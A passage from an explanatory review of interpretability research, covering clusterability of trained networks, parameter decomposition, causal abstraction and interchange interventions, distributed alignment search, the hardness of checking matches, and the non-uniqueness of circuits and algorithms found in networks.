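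These blocks are much more strongly connected to each other than Simon's weakly connected parts. A cut of 8.88 over 12 blocks means that on average 74% of a block's connection weight leaves the block. Shuffling raises this to about 77%. An earlier paper on the same experiments, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), described the trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". Trained networks can be much more separated than this. Before training, Filan and colleagues strengthened the connections within ten random groups of neurons and weakened those between groups. The pruned perceptrons ended with a cut of 5.75 (48% of the weight) and lost no accuracy.

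The number of blocks also matters. Most or all of the pruned perceptrons beat their shuffles with 4, 7 or 10 blocks, but none of the 40 networks did with two.

Spectral clustering only approximates the best division, so the comparison assumes that it comes about equally close in trained and shuffled networks. If it did worse on shuffled networks, trained networks would look more clusterable than they are. The eigenvalue bound could show that a trained network really is more clusterable than its shuffles if the trained network's cut is below the bound for them.

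Filan and colleagues also looked into why clusters form. They trained perceptrons on pairs of side-by-side digits to give the last digit of their sum. Separate groups of neurons could usefully process the two halves, and these networks were more clusterable, relative to their shuffles, than networks that saw two copies of the same digit class. But when the researchers mixed digits with pictures of vertical lines, so that different neurons could specialise in different kinds of image, the cut was only intermediate between those for the two datasets alone.

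The result that fits worst with treating clusters as functional modules comes from networks trained on random images with random labels. Networks that could not learn the labels were no more clusterable than their shuffled versions. When the dataset was small enough to memorise, all ten networks trained without dropout were more clusterable than their shuffled versions, with an average cut of 8.75 compared with 9.15. They were about as clusterable as the networks trained on real images. Random labels contain no natural subtasks, so clusters in the weights can form without any meaningful division of labour.

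### Do the clusters do different things?

Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested what such clusters do. They removed a cluster's neurons from one layer and compared the loss of accuracy with the losses from removing 19 random groups of the same size from that layer. They also searched for an image that strongly activated the whole group, since neurons that detect related features should respond to the same image.

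More clusters than expected were important, but the typical cluster often wasn't. In the perceptrons trained on MNIST, removing a cluster found from the weights did roughly 25% more damage on average than removing a random group. In the CIFAR-10 network, removing a cluster did less damage on average than removing a random group, although more clusters than expected ranked among the most damaging. Single images usually activated the clusters more strongly than they activated random groups, but there was little sign that clusters specialised in particular classes, such as one digit.

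Wiring may have to be extremely separate before functions separate. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) varied how densely two subnetworks were connected in a hand-built example. Three measures of specialisation all rose as the connections became sparser, but a network with moderately separate wiring could have almost no functional separation. By that standard, we have little reason to expect separate functions in blocks that send 70% of their weight elsewhere.

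Newer evidence comes from language models. *Neuron community discovery*, a method that does not require researchers to specify a behaviour in advance, found thousands of small groups of neurons in the eight-billion-parameter model Llama-3.1-8B. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) reports that groups of at most 128 neurons passed tests of necessity and sufficiency within at least one layer on only 10.3% of held-out prompts. The behaviours include grammatical agreement, copying and arithmetic.

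### What counts as an interaction

The size of a weight is a questionable measure of interaction. In a network whose neurons output zero for negative totals, we can double a neuron's incoming weights and bias, halve its outgoing weights, and leave the network's outputs unchanged. But this changes the graph, and it may change the best division. Filan and colleagues rescaled the weights to a standard form when they trained networks specifically to be clusterable.

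We could instead use correlations between activations, or gradients, which measure how much a small change in one quantity affects another. *Clustering units in neural networks* (Lange, Rolnick and Kording, 2022) compared eight such measures on 249 small networks trained on MNIST. "Upstream" measures count two neurons as similar if they respond similarly to changes in the input. "Downstream" measures count them as similar if they have similar effects on the output or the error. Suppose two neurons both detect a loop at the top of a digit, but one raises the score for 8 and the other raises the score for 9. An upstream measure would group them, but a downstream measure might not.

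For each measure, Lange and colleagues searched for the division of each hidden layer that gave the highest modularity. They started from a spectral division and then reassigned random neurons one at a time, sometimes accepting a slightly worse score to escape a poor solution. The four upstream measures generally produced similar groupings of neurons, as did the four downstream measures, but the upstream groupings had little in common with the downstream ones.

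The same experiments showed that a high modularity score doesn't necessarily mean that clusters have distinct functions. Dropout raised modularity more than any other kind of regularisation, although Lange and colleagues had expected it to lower modularity by spreading functions over many neurons. The number of clusters hardly changed, but neurons within a cluster became near-copies of each other, presumably so that one could replace another that dropout had disabled. The layers had 64 neurons but rarely more than six clusters, perhaps partly because of the resolution limit.

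The case for modules doesn't require any single measure to be right. If several independent measures put the boundary in the same place, that is evidence of real structure, as it is for areas of the cerebral cortex. Trained networks have met this standard only in part. Hod and colleagues found that clusters from weights and clusters from correlations scored about equally well in their tests, but this doesn't show that the boundaries match, because two quite different divisions can get similar scores.

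Lange and colleagues compared the membership of clusters, which is a better test. Much of the agreement among downstream measures was already present in untrained networks, so it probably reflects similarities between the measures themselves rather than learned structure. Agreement among upstream measures appeared only with training, which makes it the best evidence for the reply so far. But this evidence comes from networks with two hidden layers, and the downstream measures give different boundaries.

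### Dividing the parameters instead of the neurons

A neuron may take part in several unrelated computations, and one computation may involve many neurons. If so, putting each neuron in exactly one block will not separate the computations. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) therefore proposes dividing the weights instead, with a method called attribution-based parameter decomposition. The method treats all of a network's parameters as one long list of numbers and looks for several lists, called components, that add up to it. Each component should be simple, and the network should need only a few of them on any one input. Two components can contribute to the same weight, so they can share neurons.

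Storing each component takes as much memory as the entire network. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) introduced a more practical successor. According to *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), the new method uses much smaller pieces and learns to predict which ones matter on each input. Each piece, or subcomponent, belongs to a single weight matrix, detects one pattern in the incoming activations and writes one pattern to the output.

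*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended this to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The method trains a second network to give each subcomponent an importance between 0 and 1 at every position in the text. Removing any combination of subcomponents with importance 0, wholly or partly, should not change the model's output. Nobody can test every combination, so the method tests random ones and searches for the most damaging ones.

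Under this requirement, two subcomponents that cancel each other both count as important, because removing only one would change the output. The method is designed to keep such pairs, which greedy circuit search keeps only because it gets stuck.

The final decomposition had 9,972 active subcomponents, and the model needed an average of 205 of them (about 2%) at each position. Subcomponents in the attention layers typically spanned several heads, so a search that includes or excludes whole heads could not have isolated them.

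The reconstruction is far from exact. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the subcomponents judged important, the model's prediction error rose from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, a level the original model had reached after 8% to 12% of its training. A search for damaging combinations of the supposedly unimportant subcomponents produced a KL divergence from the original output of 0.83 after 20 optimisation steps and 25 after 160, so some of those subcomponents matter a great deal in the wrong combination. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness to such searches isn't necessarily desirable, but they don't claim to have found the ideal training objectives.

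A network can also use few subcomponents at a time without being nearly decomposable. The 205 subcomponents in use at one position could all interact strongly, and so could a different set at the next position. To find modules in Simon's sense, someone would still have to group the subcomponents and show that the groups interact weakly. Bushnaq and colleagues developed a method for grouping them but rarely used it, because most subcomponents were interpretable individually.

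## How is a high-level causal model matched to a network, and how hard is the match?

To match a causal model to a network, a researcher proposes which activations correspond to each of the model's variables, then changes those activations and compares the network's output with the model's prediction. Testing a proposed match on a sample of inputs is easy, but confirming that it holds on every input is coNP-hard. Gradient descent can search for a match quickly, but it isn't guaranteed to find the best one. Finding the causal model itself is feasible only under strong assumptions.

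### Causal models and interventions

A causal model consists of variables, the values each can take, and a rule for computing each variable from others. A neural network is a causal model with one variable per unit. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, use a much smaller causal model to describe how a network might add three numbers. The smaller model first computes S = x + y and then outputs S + z.

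An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, overriding the rule that normally computes it. Suppose a model computes S = x + y and then outputs S + z. On the input (1, 2, 3), it outputs 6. If we set S to 9, it outputs 12, even though x and y still add up to 3. A rival model that computes S = y + z and then outputs x + S matches the first on every input, but if we set its S to 9, it outputs 10. So we can use interventions to distinguish two models even when their outputs match on every input.

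### Constructive abstraction

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, define what it means for a small causal model to describe a large one correctly. Their most demanding definition is called constructive abstraction. Applied to a network, it has three parts:

1. We divide the network's units into blocks, one for each variable of the high-level model. An extra block holds any units that correspond to nothing in that model.
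2. For each variable, a function translates the activations in its block into a value of the variable.
3. For every input and every intervention on whole blocks, intervening on the network and then translating the result must agree with translating first and then intervening on the high-level model.

If we write L for the network, H for the high-level model and τ for the translation, the third part says that

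τ(L with I set to i, run on x) = H with τ(I set to i), run on τ(x).

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates the match with a small network. The network has four inputs, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. The high-level model has a variable B₁, which is 1 if the first two inputs are equal, and a variable B₂, which is 1 if the last two are equal. Its output is 1 if B₁ and B₂ are equal.

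The block for B₁ contains two neurons from the first hidden layer. One outputs x₁ − x₂ if that is positive and zero otherwise, and the other does the same for x₂ − x₁. Both are zero when the inputs are equal, and exactly one is positive when they differ. The translation therefore sets B₁ to 1 if the two neurons have the same activation. It discards which input was larger, which is allowed because the rest of the network responds the same way in either case. Beckers and Halpern similarly warn against replacing three variables with their total if two settings with the same total can lead to different outcomes.

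The second hidden layer goes entirely into the extra block. Its four neurons have no counterpart in the high-level model, but the network would not work without them. In a causal abstraction, the units in the extra block keep running normally, whereas researchers testing a circuit ablate the units outside it.

Looser definitions can admit absurd matches. Beckers and Halpern show that, under one earlier definition, two unrelated models can count as abstractions of each other if each has only one possible setting of its inputs and no interventions are allowed on either. Constructive abstraction avoids this, but it also excludes some sensible descriptions, such as describing an object by its kinetic energy, which depends on mass and speed, and its potential energy, which depends on mass and height. Mass can't be assigned to just one of the two. Lorenz and Tull (2026) report in *Causal and Compositional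 Abstraction* that there is still no consensus on which of several related definitions is right for which situation.

### Swapping activations between inputs

Geiger and colleagues set a block of neurons to values that the network produces on another input, though in principle we could use any values. This interchange intervention is activation patching applied to one block. It replaces the block's values in a run on a base input with those from a run on a source input, and the high-level model predicts exactly what the output should be.

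Suppose the base is (1, 2, 3) and the source is (4, 5, 9). If the block holds x + y, the network should add 4 + 5 from the source to z = 3 from the base and output 12. If the block holds y + z, the network should output 1 + 5 + 9 = 15.

However, a block that held only z would also give 12, since 1 + 2 + 9 = 12, so that output would not show which value the block holds. The source (2, 4, 7) is better because it differs from the base by 1, 2 and 4, so every hypothesis predicts a different output.

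| What the block holds | Output with source (4, 5, 9) | Output with source (2, 4, 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | 6 | 6 |
| x | 9 | 7 |
| y | 9 | 8 |
| z | 12 | 10 |
| x + y | 12 | 9 |
| x + z | 15 | 11 |
| y + z | 15 | 12 |
| x + y + z | 18 | 13 |

The source in the original paper, (4, 5, 6), is less informative because all three numbers rise by 3, so each of the three partial sums predicts 12.

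Even a well-chosen swap tests only one pair of inputs, but Geiger and colleagues require the prediction to hold for every pair. If x, y and z are digits from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 inputs and a million pairs. Showing that another block holds z takes a further set of tests.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of these swaps for which the network's output matches the model's prediction. If a block holds x + y, its IIA is 100% under the correct model. Under the rival model, in which the block holds y + z, its IIA is 6.7%, because the two models' predictions agree only when x and z change by the same amount.

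A perfect score is unusual for networks trained on real tasks. IIA also treats all wrong outputs alike, so if the correct output is 12, an output of 13 counts the same as 25. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, propose measuring the distance between the predicted and actual results, and taking either the largest distance over all interventions or an average. A match with 99% IIA can still have a very large maximum distance if the results of the remaining 1% of swaps are far from the predictions.

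### When no set of neurons will do

Constructive abstraction assigns each neuron to at most one variable, but a network may spread a variable over many neurons that also carry other information. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a network that computes "p and q", where p and q are each 0 or 1. Its two hidden neurons are

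h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q and h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q,

and it outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8. This gives the right answer on all four inputs.

Suppose h₁ is proposed to hold p. To test this, we take a base with p = 0 and q = 1 and a source where both are 1. Replacing the base's p with the source's should give "true". But h₁ is 0.60 on the source and h₂ is 0.94 on the base, which adds up to only 1.54, so the network outputs "false". The swap fails because h₁ also carries some information about q.

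This is the only one of the 16 possible swaps of h₁ that fails, so the IIA is 94%. That score is less impressive given that a network that always output "false" would score 75%, since "false" is the correct output for 12 of the 16 swaps.

If we rotate the plane of the two activations by 20 degrees, the new coordinates are exactly p and q. Swapping the first coordinate then gives the predicted output every time. The network stores each variable along its own direction in activation space rather than in its own neuron.

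### Distributed alignment search

Distributed alignment search (DAS) is a method for learning such a rotation. The researcher supplies the high-level model and chooses a layer and a number of dimensions, k, for the variable. The method then works as follows:

1. Start with a random rotation of the layer's activations.
2. Run the network on a base and a source, and rotate both sets of activations.
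3. Replace the first k coordinates of the base with those of the source, rotate back, and let the network finish its calculation.
4. Measure how far the output is from the high-level model's prediction, and adjust the rotation slightly to reduce the error.
5. Repeat with other pairs of inputs, without ever changing the network's weights or the high-level model.

The swap in the third step has a simple formula. If P projects activations onto the k chosen directions, the new activations are

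h_new = h_base + P(h_source − h_base).

The alignment map here is the rotation. A neuron can contribute to several of the rotated coordinates, so the blocks are now groups of directions. The high-level model is a constructive abstraction of the rotated network.

Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a small network that receives four objects, w, x, y and z, and decides whether w = x has the same truth value as y = z. They compared it with two methods that use only whole neurons. One used the set of neurons closest to the learned rotation, and the other searched by brute force through groups of neighbouring neurons. The table gives the best IIA in the first hidden layer, where chance is about 50%.

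| Variables in the high-level model | DAS | Closest neurons | Brute force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether w = x and whether y = z | 100% | 73% | 60% |
| Only whether w = x | 99% | 60% | 64% |
| The identity of w | 52% | 46% | 50% |

These are the best of three runs, measured on the same swaps that DAS used to learn the rotation. Accuracy on new swaps could be lower. The brute-force search was also far from exhaustive. In the first row, the neurons closest to the DAS solution scored 13 points higher than anything the search found. The comparison therefore shows that DAS beats a limited search over neurons, but not how well the best set of neurons would do.

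### What a perfect score leaves open

A match with 100% IIA may still describe the network wrongly. Geiger and colleagues found this with BERT, a language model they used to judge whether one sentence implies another. The sentences in each pair differed by one word, as in "someone in a taxi" and "someone in a car". The high-level model had one variable for whether the first word implies the second and another for whether the sentence contains a negation, which reverses the answer. DAS found a perfect match in layer 9.

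They then learned a second rotation inside the directions assigned to the first variable. Part of that space held the identity of the first sentence's word, with an IIA of up to 98%. BERT was apparently storing the two words there rather than the relation between them. The original test couldn't detect this because replacing both words changes the output in the same way as replacing the relation. In the network that compares objects, the same check gave only about 51%, so that network seems to represent equality itself.

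DAS can also find matches in networks that have learned nothing. Geiger and colleagues applied it to untrained networks that performed at chance on the task of comparing objects. It could not raise the IIA in small networks, but it could when the hidden layers were orders of magnitude larger than the input, because some of the huge number of random directions happen to influence the output in the right way. A high score in a very wide layer is therefore weaker evidence. The problem gets much worse if the alignment map can be any function instead of a rotation.

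### Three numbers in GPT-2

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, tested the addition example on a real language model. They trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers between 1 and 10 until it made no mistakes. At each of its 12 layers, they used DAS to look for seven possible variables: each number alone, the sum of each pair, and the total.

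Up to layer 4, Pîslar and colleagues could locate x, y and z separately, so the network had not yet added anything. By layer 11, they could locate only the total. In between, x + y matched better than either of the other partial sums. They suggest this is because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so at y it can already use x but not z.

Even x + y was only partly accurate in the middle layers. The total matched perfectly at every layer, including the early ones, where x, y and z are still separate and the network clearly hasn't computed it. A perfect match is therefore very weak evidence that the network represents the total. Any set of directions that carries everything relevant about the input will pass the test, because replacing its values with those from a source input makes the network give the source's answer.

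Pîslar and colleagues conclude that the network's middle layers represent different quantities for different inputs. They therefore combine several high-level models and learn which one to use for each input. Some inputs may get a model with no intermediate variables, which is always faithful but explains nothing. This creates a trade-off between the share of inputs the combination explains and its accuracy on them. On the addition task and a logic task, the combinations explained more inputs than single models did at every level of accuracy.

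### Checking a proposed match

Checking a match is the easiest of the three tasks if we accept a statistical answer. Each swap with one source takes two runs of the network. If the true IIA is below 99%, the chance that 459 random swaps all succeed is less than 1%, however large the network is. But random swaps are unlikely to reveal a failure that happens on one input in a billion.

An exact check has to cover every swap, and a network with 100 inputs, each 0 or 1, has about 10⁶⁰ pairs of a base and a source. A brief literature search found no published proof that exact checking is hard, but an elementary argument shows that it is.

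Checking whether a high-level model exactly matches a network is coNP-hard. The proof starts from a coNP-complete problem, which is to decide whether a network of Boolean units with a single output outputs 1 on every input. Consider a high-level model with the same inputs, no intermediate variables, and a rule that always sets the output to 1. This model matches the network exactly if and only if the network always outputs 1, so any method that checks matches exactly would also solve the coNP-complete problem.

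That argument relies on not knowing whether the network gives the right outputs, but a small change shows that the problem is just as hard when we do know. Let F be the Boolean network from before, and add an extra input t and two hidden units, a and c, that both copy t. The new network outputs a when F outputs 1 and c when F outputs 0, so it outputs t either way. We propose a high-level model that sets its one variable, S, to t and outputs S, and we match S with a.

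Swapping a changes the output as predicted when F outputs 1, but has no effect when F outputs 0, because the network then uses c instead. So the match is exact if and only if F always outputs 1. The unit c works much like a backup head in the IOI circuit, and the hard part is finding out whether the network ever uses it.

A single failed swap disproves a match. So if the translation functions are quick to compute, exact checking over interchange interventions is also in coNP, and a SAT solver could search for a failed swap.

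The closest published results, by Beckers and colleagues, address the related question of whether an approximate abstraction can be made exact by changing only the rules of one of the two models. For constructive translations, they give a method that finds suitable rules for the low-level model in time polynomial in the product of the number of interventions and the number of input settings. The number of input settings grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so the method is not fast in practice. For other translations, their bound also assumes that the computer can guess correctly at each step, as in the definition of NP.

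### Finding a match for a given model

If we restrict the search to whole neurons, each neuron can be assigned to one of the variables or to none. With two variables, 16 neurons allow about 43 million assignments, and the 768 activations that BERT keeps at each token position allow about 10³⁶⁶.

As with circuits, a large number of candidates doesn't by itself make the search hard. But if the size of the block is limited, the search includes as a special case the patching problem that Adolfi and colleagues proved NP-complete. In that case, the high-level model's only intermediate variable is the final answer, and the model is tested on one base and one source. A match is then a block of at most k neurons that brings over the source's output, which is their problem. If the match must hold for every input, the question is whether some assignment works for all of them, which has the same form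 as the global circuit problem in Σ₂ᵖ. This doesn't prove that matching is equally hard, and no published result seems to settle it.

DAS avoids searching through assignments by using gradient descent to learn a rotation. A rotation of 768 dimensions has about 295,000 adjustable numbers, and gradient descent can adjust all of them at once. But it may stop at a rotation that no small change improves, even though a very different one would score higher. A low IIA can therefore mean either that no match exists or that DAS failed to find it. A high IIA is evidence of a match, which the researcher can test again on new inputs. How hard it is to find the best rotation also appears to be an open question.

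The researcher still has to choose the layer and the number of dimensions. Boundless DAS also learns the number of dimensions, but it still starts from a high-level model that someone has written.

### Finding the model itself

We can easily list plausible algorithms for addition. Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) point out in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* that we can't do this for a task we don't understand ourselves, such as predicting how a protein folds.

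One solution is to fix the blocks first. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) takes clusters of low-level variables as given and defines one high-level variable for each. An algorithm can then construct the rest of the model. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a general theory, also describes how to build a high-level model from a low-level one and an alignment. These approaches are useful when we already know which variables belong together, as we might with voters in the same district, but in a neural network that is usually what we are trying to find out.

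Other methods learn the blocks or the translation but need different information. Saulus and colleagues review several that require data from both the network and the high-level model, so the high-level model must already exist. Another method, targeted reduction, builds the high-level model around one variable the researcher has already chosen. It uses data from shift interventions, which add an amount to a variable instead of replacing its value.

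A 2024 method by Zhu and colleagues needs neither a high-level model nor a target. According to Saulus and colleagues, it assumes that every rule in both models is linear, that the translation between the models is linear, and that each low-level variable belongs to only one high-level variable. The first assumption excludes nearly all neural networks of interest, because without nonlinear steps, their many layers could compute nothing that a single layer couldn't.

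Saulus and colleagues drop the linearity assumption and instead assume that the network's connections have a simple pattern. Suppose three neurons each feed the same three neurons in a later layer. That takes nine arrows, but a single intermediate factor with three arrows in and three out describes the same connections. Their method looks for a small number of factors such that neuron i feeds neuron j if and only if i feeds some factor that feeds j. These factors become the variables of the high-level model, and a neuron can be connected to several of them.

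Saulus and colleagues prove that the resulting model is an abstraction of the original system, in a weaker sense than constructive abstraction. To ensure that the factors are essentially unique, they also assume that each factor has "anchors", low-level variables that feed only that factor or receive input only from it. The researcher doesn't need to know which variables are the anchors. They tested the theory on simulated systems with a known abstraction. They also applied the method to a network trained on arithmetic, but analysed the result only qualitatively.

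Finding the smallest number of factors for a given pattern of arrows is NP-hard in general, so the practical version of the method, like DAS, minimises an error by gradient descent. The assumption of a simple pattern can also hold trivially. In a fully connected network, every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next, so one factor per pair of neighbouring layers accounts for all the arrows. That factor has to carry everything the next layer uses, so we learn nothing about the algorithm from it. To get a more informative model, the method has to ignore some of the weaker connections, and the variables it finds will depend on which ones it ignores.

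## Is there a single correct circuit or algorithm to find?

There usually isn't a single correct circuit or algorithm if the only requirement is passing the current tests. In networks small enough for a computer to check every candidate, dozens of circuits reproduce the behaviour perfectly, and more than one algorithm matches the activations. If the alignment map can be any invertible function, then under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm that solves the task can be matched to any network that solves it. Researchers can rule out many of these matches by restricting the maps or testing on new inputs, but nobody has shown that either method leaves exactly one.

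### Identifiability

Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data determine its parameters. Suppose we know that y = abx. Measurements of x and y determine the product ab, but not a and b separately, however many we collect.

Méloux and colleagues apply this idea to interpretability. An explanation of a network is identifiable if it is the only one that meets the stated criteria. They call two explanations incompatible if they explain the same behaviour with the same kind of simplification, but describe different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Researchers rarely say they expect a unique explanation, but they often write as if they do. For example, Wang and colleagues wrote about discovering "the circuit" for the IOI task.

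### Trying every candidate

Méloux and colleagues trained small perceptrons to compute logic functions such as XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each. Its 18 connections have 262,144 subsets, few enough for a computer to test every circuit.

They searched in two directions. In the first, they ran each circuit alone, with the rest of the network deleted, and kept the circuits that made no errors. They then looked for every way to read the neurons in each of these circuits as logic gates. A reading gives each neuron a threshold and treats activations above it as 1 and those below it as 0. Each neuron's value must then follow from the values of the neurons that feed it, through a gate such as AND or OR.

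In the second direction, they started with an algorithm and looked for neurons that matched its intermediate steps with an IIA of 100%. They tested two algorithms on the main example, and all 56 formulas for XOR with up to three levels of logic gates on a second network of the same size.

| | Main example | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect circuits | 85 | 59 |
| Readings of those circuits | 45,543 | 114,230 |
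| Average readings per circuit | 536 | 1,936 |
| Algorithms tested | 2 | 56 |
| Algorithms with a perfect match | 2 | 4 |
| Matches, over all algorithms | 159 | 12 |

The circuit, its interpretation, the algorithm and the algorithm's location are all not unique. A faster search method would not help, even if P equals NP, because this search already covered every circuit and found 85 perfect ones, with no rule for choosing among them.

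### What the counts include

The counts are higher than the number of really different explanations, because Méloux and colleagues don't require circuits to be minimal. They count a working circuit again if it has an extra connection that makes no difference.

Many of the readings are also nearly the same. The appendix lists all 24 readings of one circuit in the second network. In half of them, one neuron is read as NAND (1 unless both inputs are 1) and another as NOR (1 only if both inputs are 0). NOR is never 1 when NAND is 0, so a later neuron that copies the NAND neuron always has the same value as one that outputs 1 if either neuron is 1. The list counts these as two different gates. If we compare only the neurons' values on the four possible inputs, the 24 readings reduce to six. Interventions could set NAND to 0 and NOR to 1, which might rule out some readings, but the test for readings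 doesn't use interventions.

Some of the remaining ambiguity comes from forcing every variable to be 0 or 1. Each of the two first-layer neurons in this circuit has three ranges of activation, depending on whether the input contains zero, one or two 1s. A threshold can go on either side of the middle range, and each choice gives a different gate. A variable with three values would describe each neuron better.

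The four matching algorithms also reduce to two, because two of them are the others with 0 and 1 exchanged at some steps, and they use the same neurons. The remaining two are the formula "A or B, but not both" and a longer version that checks "A or B" a second time. Each has more than one location in the network, so some ambiguity remains after we remove the duplicates.

### Larger networks and more training

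The number of explanations grows quickly with the size of the network. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of algorithm matches from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match, and none had exactly one reading. They tested only circuits that leave out more than 30% of the network, so a full search would find even more.

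When a network of fixed size had to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell significantly as gates were added, up to four, with no clear change beyond that. This fits the idea that spare capacity leaves room for alternative explanations. It gives some hope that language models have fewer competing explanations, since they use the same parameters for a huge number of tasks, but they also have vastly more units.

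Continuing training to a very low error modestly reduced the number of matching algorithms, but not the number of locations per algorithm. Adding noise to the inputs reduced the average number of circuits from 52.3 to 28.6 but raised the average number of readings from 107,000 to 285,000. Some untrained networks that computed a gate by chance also had several explanations.

They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. It had two layers of 128 neurons followed by three layers of three neurons, which were small enough to search. They found 3,209 working circuits in those three layers. Each of these, combined with all of the earlier layers, is a working circuit for the full network, so the full network has at least 3,209. But the network was designed to narrow to three neurons, so we can infer little from it about how many circuits a typical network of its size would have.

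### Matching any algorithm to any network

In the matches that Méloux and colleagues counted, each variable corresponds to a set of whole neurons. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, examined what happens at the other extreme, where the alignment map can be any invertible function of a layer's activations. They proved that any algorithm is then a causal abstraction of any network, under five assumptions:

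1. The possible inputs can be put in a list, even an infinite one. This is true of texts and digital images.
2. Two different inputs never produce the same activations in any layer. This is called input-injectivity, and it means that every layer preserves all the information about the input.
3. For each layer and each possible output, some activations in that layer lead to that output. This is output-surjectivity.
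4. The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The last assumption limits what "any algorithm" means. A network that adds numbers matches every algorithm for addition, however strange, but not an algorithm for multiplication. The theorem also covers only interventions that use values some input can produce, such as the swaps in DAS.

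The proof builds the alignment map one layer at a time:

1. Give a different label to every set of activations that can occur in the layer. By input-injectivity, the label identifies the input.
2. Choose new coordinates for the layer so that each coordinate contains the whole label. Assign one coordinate to each high-level variable in this layer and leave at least one unassigned.
3. To read a variable's value, take the label from its coordinate, look up the input, and run the algorithm on that input until it reaches the variable.
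4. Now consider a swap, which puts labels from two inputs side by side. No input produces this combination, so we are free to choose which activations it stands for. The labels show which swap took place, so we can work out what the algorithm would output after it. We choose activations from which the rest of the network gives that output. Output-surjectivity guarantees that some exist, and there are enough of them to give each combination its own, which keeps the map invertible.
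5. Move to the next layer, where the activations that can occur now include those produced by earlier swaps.

In the network that adds three numbers, suppose the base (1, 2, 3) has the label 17 and the source (4, 5, 9) has the label 52. In the new coordinates, they become (17, 17) and (52, 52), and swapping the source's first coordinate into the base gives (52, 17). If we claim that this coordinate holds x + y, the output should be 12, so we let (52, 17) stand for activations that make the network output 12. If we claim that it holds y + z, we choose activations that produce 15 instead. Either way the IIA is 100%, because the alignment map computes the answer and the network only has to turn it into an output.

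### How mild are the assumptions?

Input-injectivity, which means that different inputs always produce different activations, is probably the most questionable assumption. Sutter and colleagues prove that randomly initialised transformers almost surely have this property, if we ignore numerical rounding. Perceptrons can lose information, because a neuron may output zero for many different weighted sums of its inputs. But Sutter and colleagues never saw two inputs produce the same activations in the perceptrons they tested.

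The labels don't distinguish information in a layer that the network uses from information it doesn't. In GPT-2 small trained to add three numbers, x, y and z, only the total could be located by layer 11. An unrestricted map might still recover x, y and z from tiny differences in the activations, even if those differences have no effect on the output. A match that depends on them shows what could be computed from the layer, which may be very different from what the later layers compute.

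### Perfect matches in untrained networks

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore ran DAS with a reversible neural network in place of the rotation. Adding layers or neurons to this network allows more complex maps.

The first experiment used a task in which a network decides whether w = x has the same truth value as y = z. When the maps were rotations, the IIA for the equality variables dropped substantially in the third layer of the trained network. When the map was a reversible network, the IIA was nearly perfect in every layer. The variables therefore seem harder to find late in the trained network if the map is a rotation, but not if it is the more powerful reversible network. On randomly initialised networks, the most complex maps reached an IIA of over 80%, where chance is about 50%.

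They also tested the IOI task on Pythia language models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. The high-level model had a single variable for the order of the names, either ABAB (as in "Mary and John … Mary gave a drink to") or ABBA. The reversible network achieved an IIA of 100% on randomly initialised models of every size. These models had not been trained, so the alignment map must have learned to do the task itself. The reversible network also matched the algorithm, less accurately, to the two smallest trained models, which never learn the task. These results go further than the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task.

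Simpler maps did better as training went on. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at around step 3,000. An eight-layer reversible network was nearly perfect throughout training, while those with one or two layers reached a perfect score only later. Rotations came close to a perfect score only on the fully trained model, and their IIA roughly followed the model's accuracy.

Sutter and colleagues have the intuition that rotations measure what the model has learned, but say they can't justify it formally. Rotations also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that they too can learn part of the task.

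All the maps failed for one variable, the identity of w. When the high-level model stored it, the IIA stayed around 50% even with the reversible network. Other tests suggested that the activations contained the information, so Sutter and colleagues think the reversible network was too small to use it. So in practice, researchers can't yet match every algorithm to every network.

### Does a rock run a program?

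Philosophers faced a similar problem before anyone searched for algorithms in neural networks. In 1988, Hilary Putnam argued that if running a program only means passing through a matching sequence of states, almost any physical object runs almost any program. For example, a rock passes through many physical states as it warms in the sun. If we label the first state as the first step of a program, the next state as the second step, and so on, then by this definition the rock has run the program. John Searle made a similar argument in 1992.

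David Chalmers replied that the match between program and object has to be stricter. Each part of the program's state should correspond to a separate part of the object. The causal relations among the parts should also match, including what would have happened if the state had been different. Labelling a rock's states after the fact doesn't meet these conditions.

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger and colleagues describe the theorem by Sutter and colleagues as an even stronger triviality argument. The matches it constructs have separate parts and correctly predict the result of every allowed intervention. Chalmers's conditions therefore don't exclude them, at least if we may first translate the activations into any coordinates we like.

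Geiger and colleagues accept that, in a minimal sense, the network implements all of these algorithms, because a researcher could use any of the maps to control the network exactly as its algorithm predicts. But they deny that every true claim of this kind is a good explanation.

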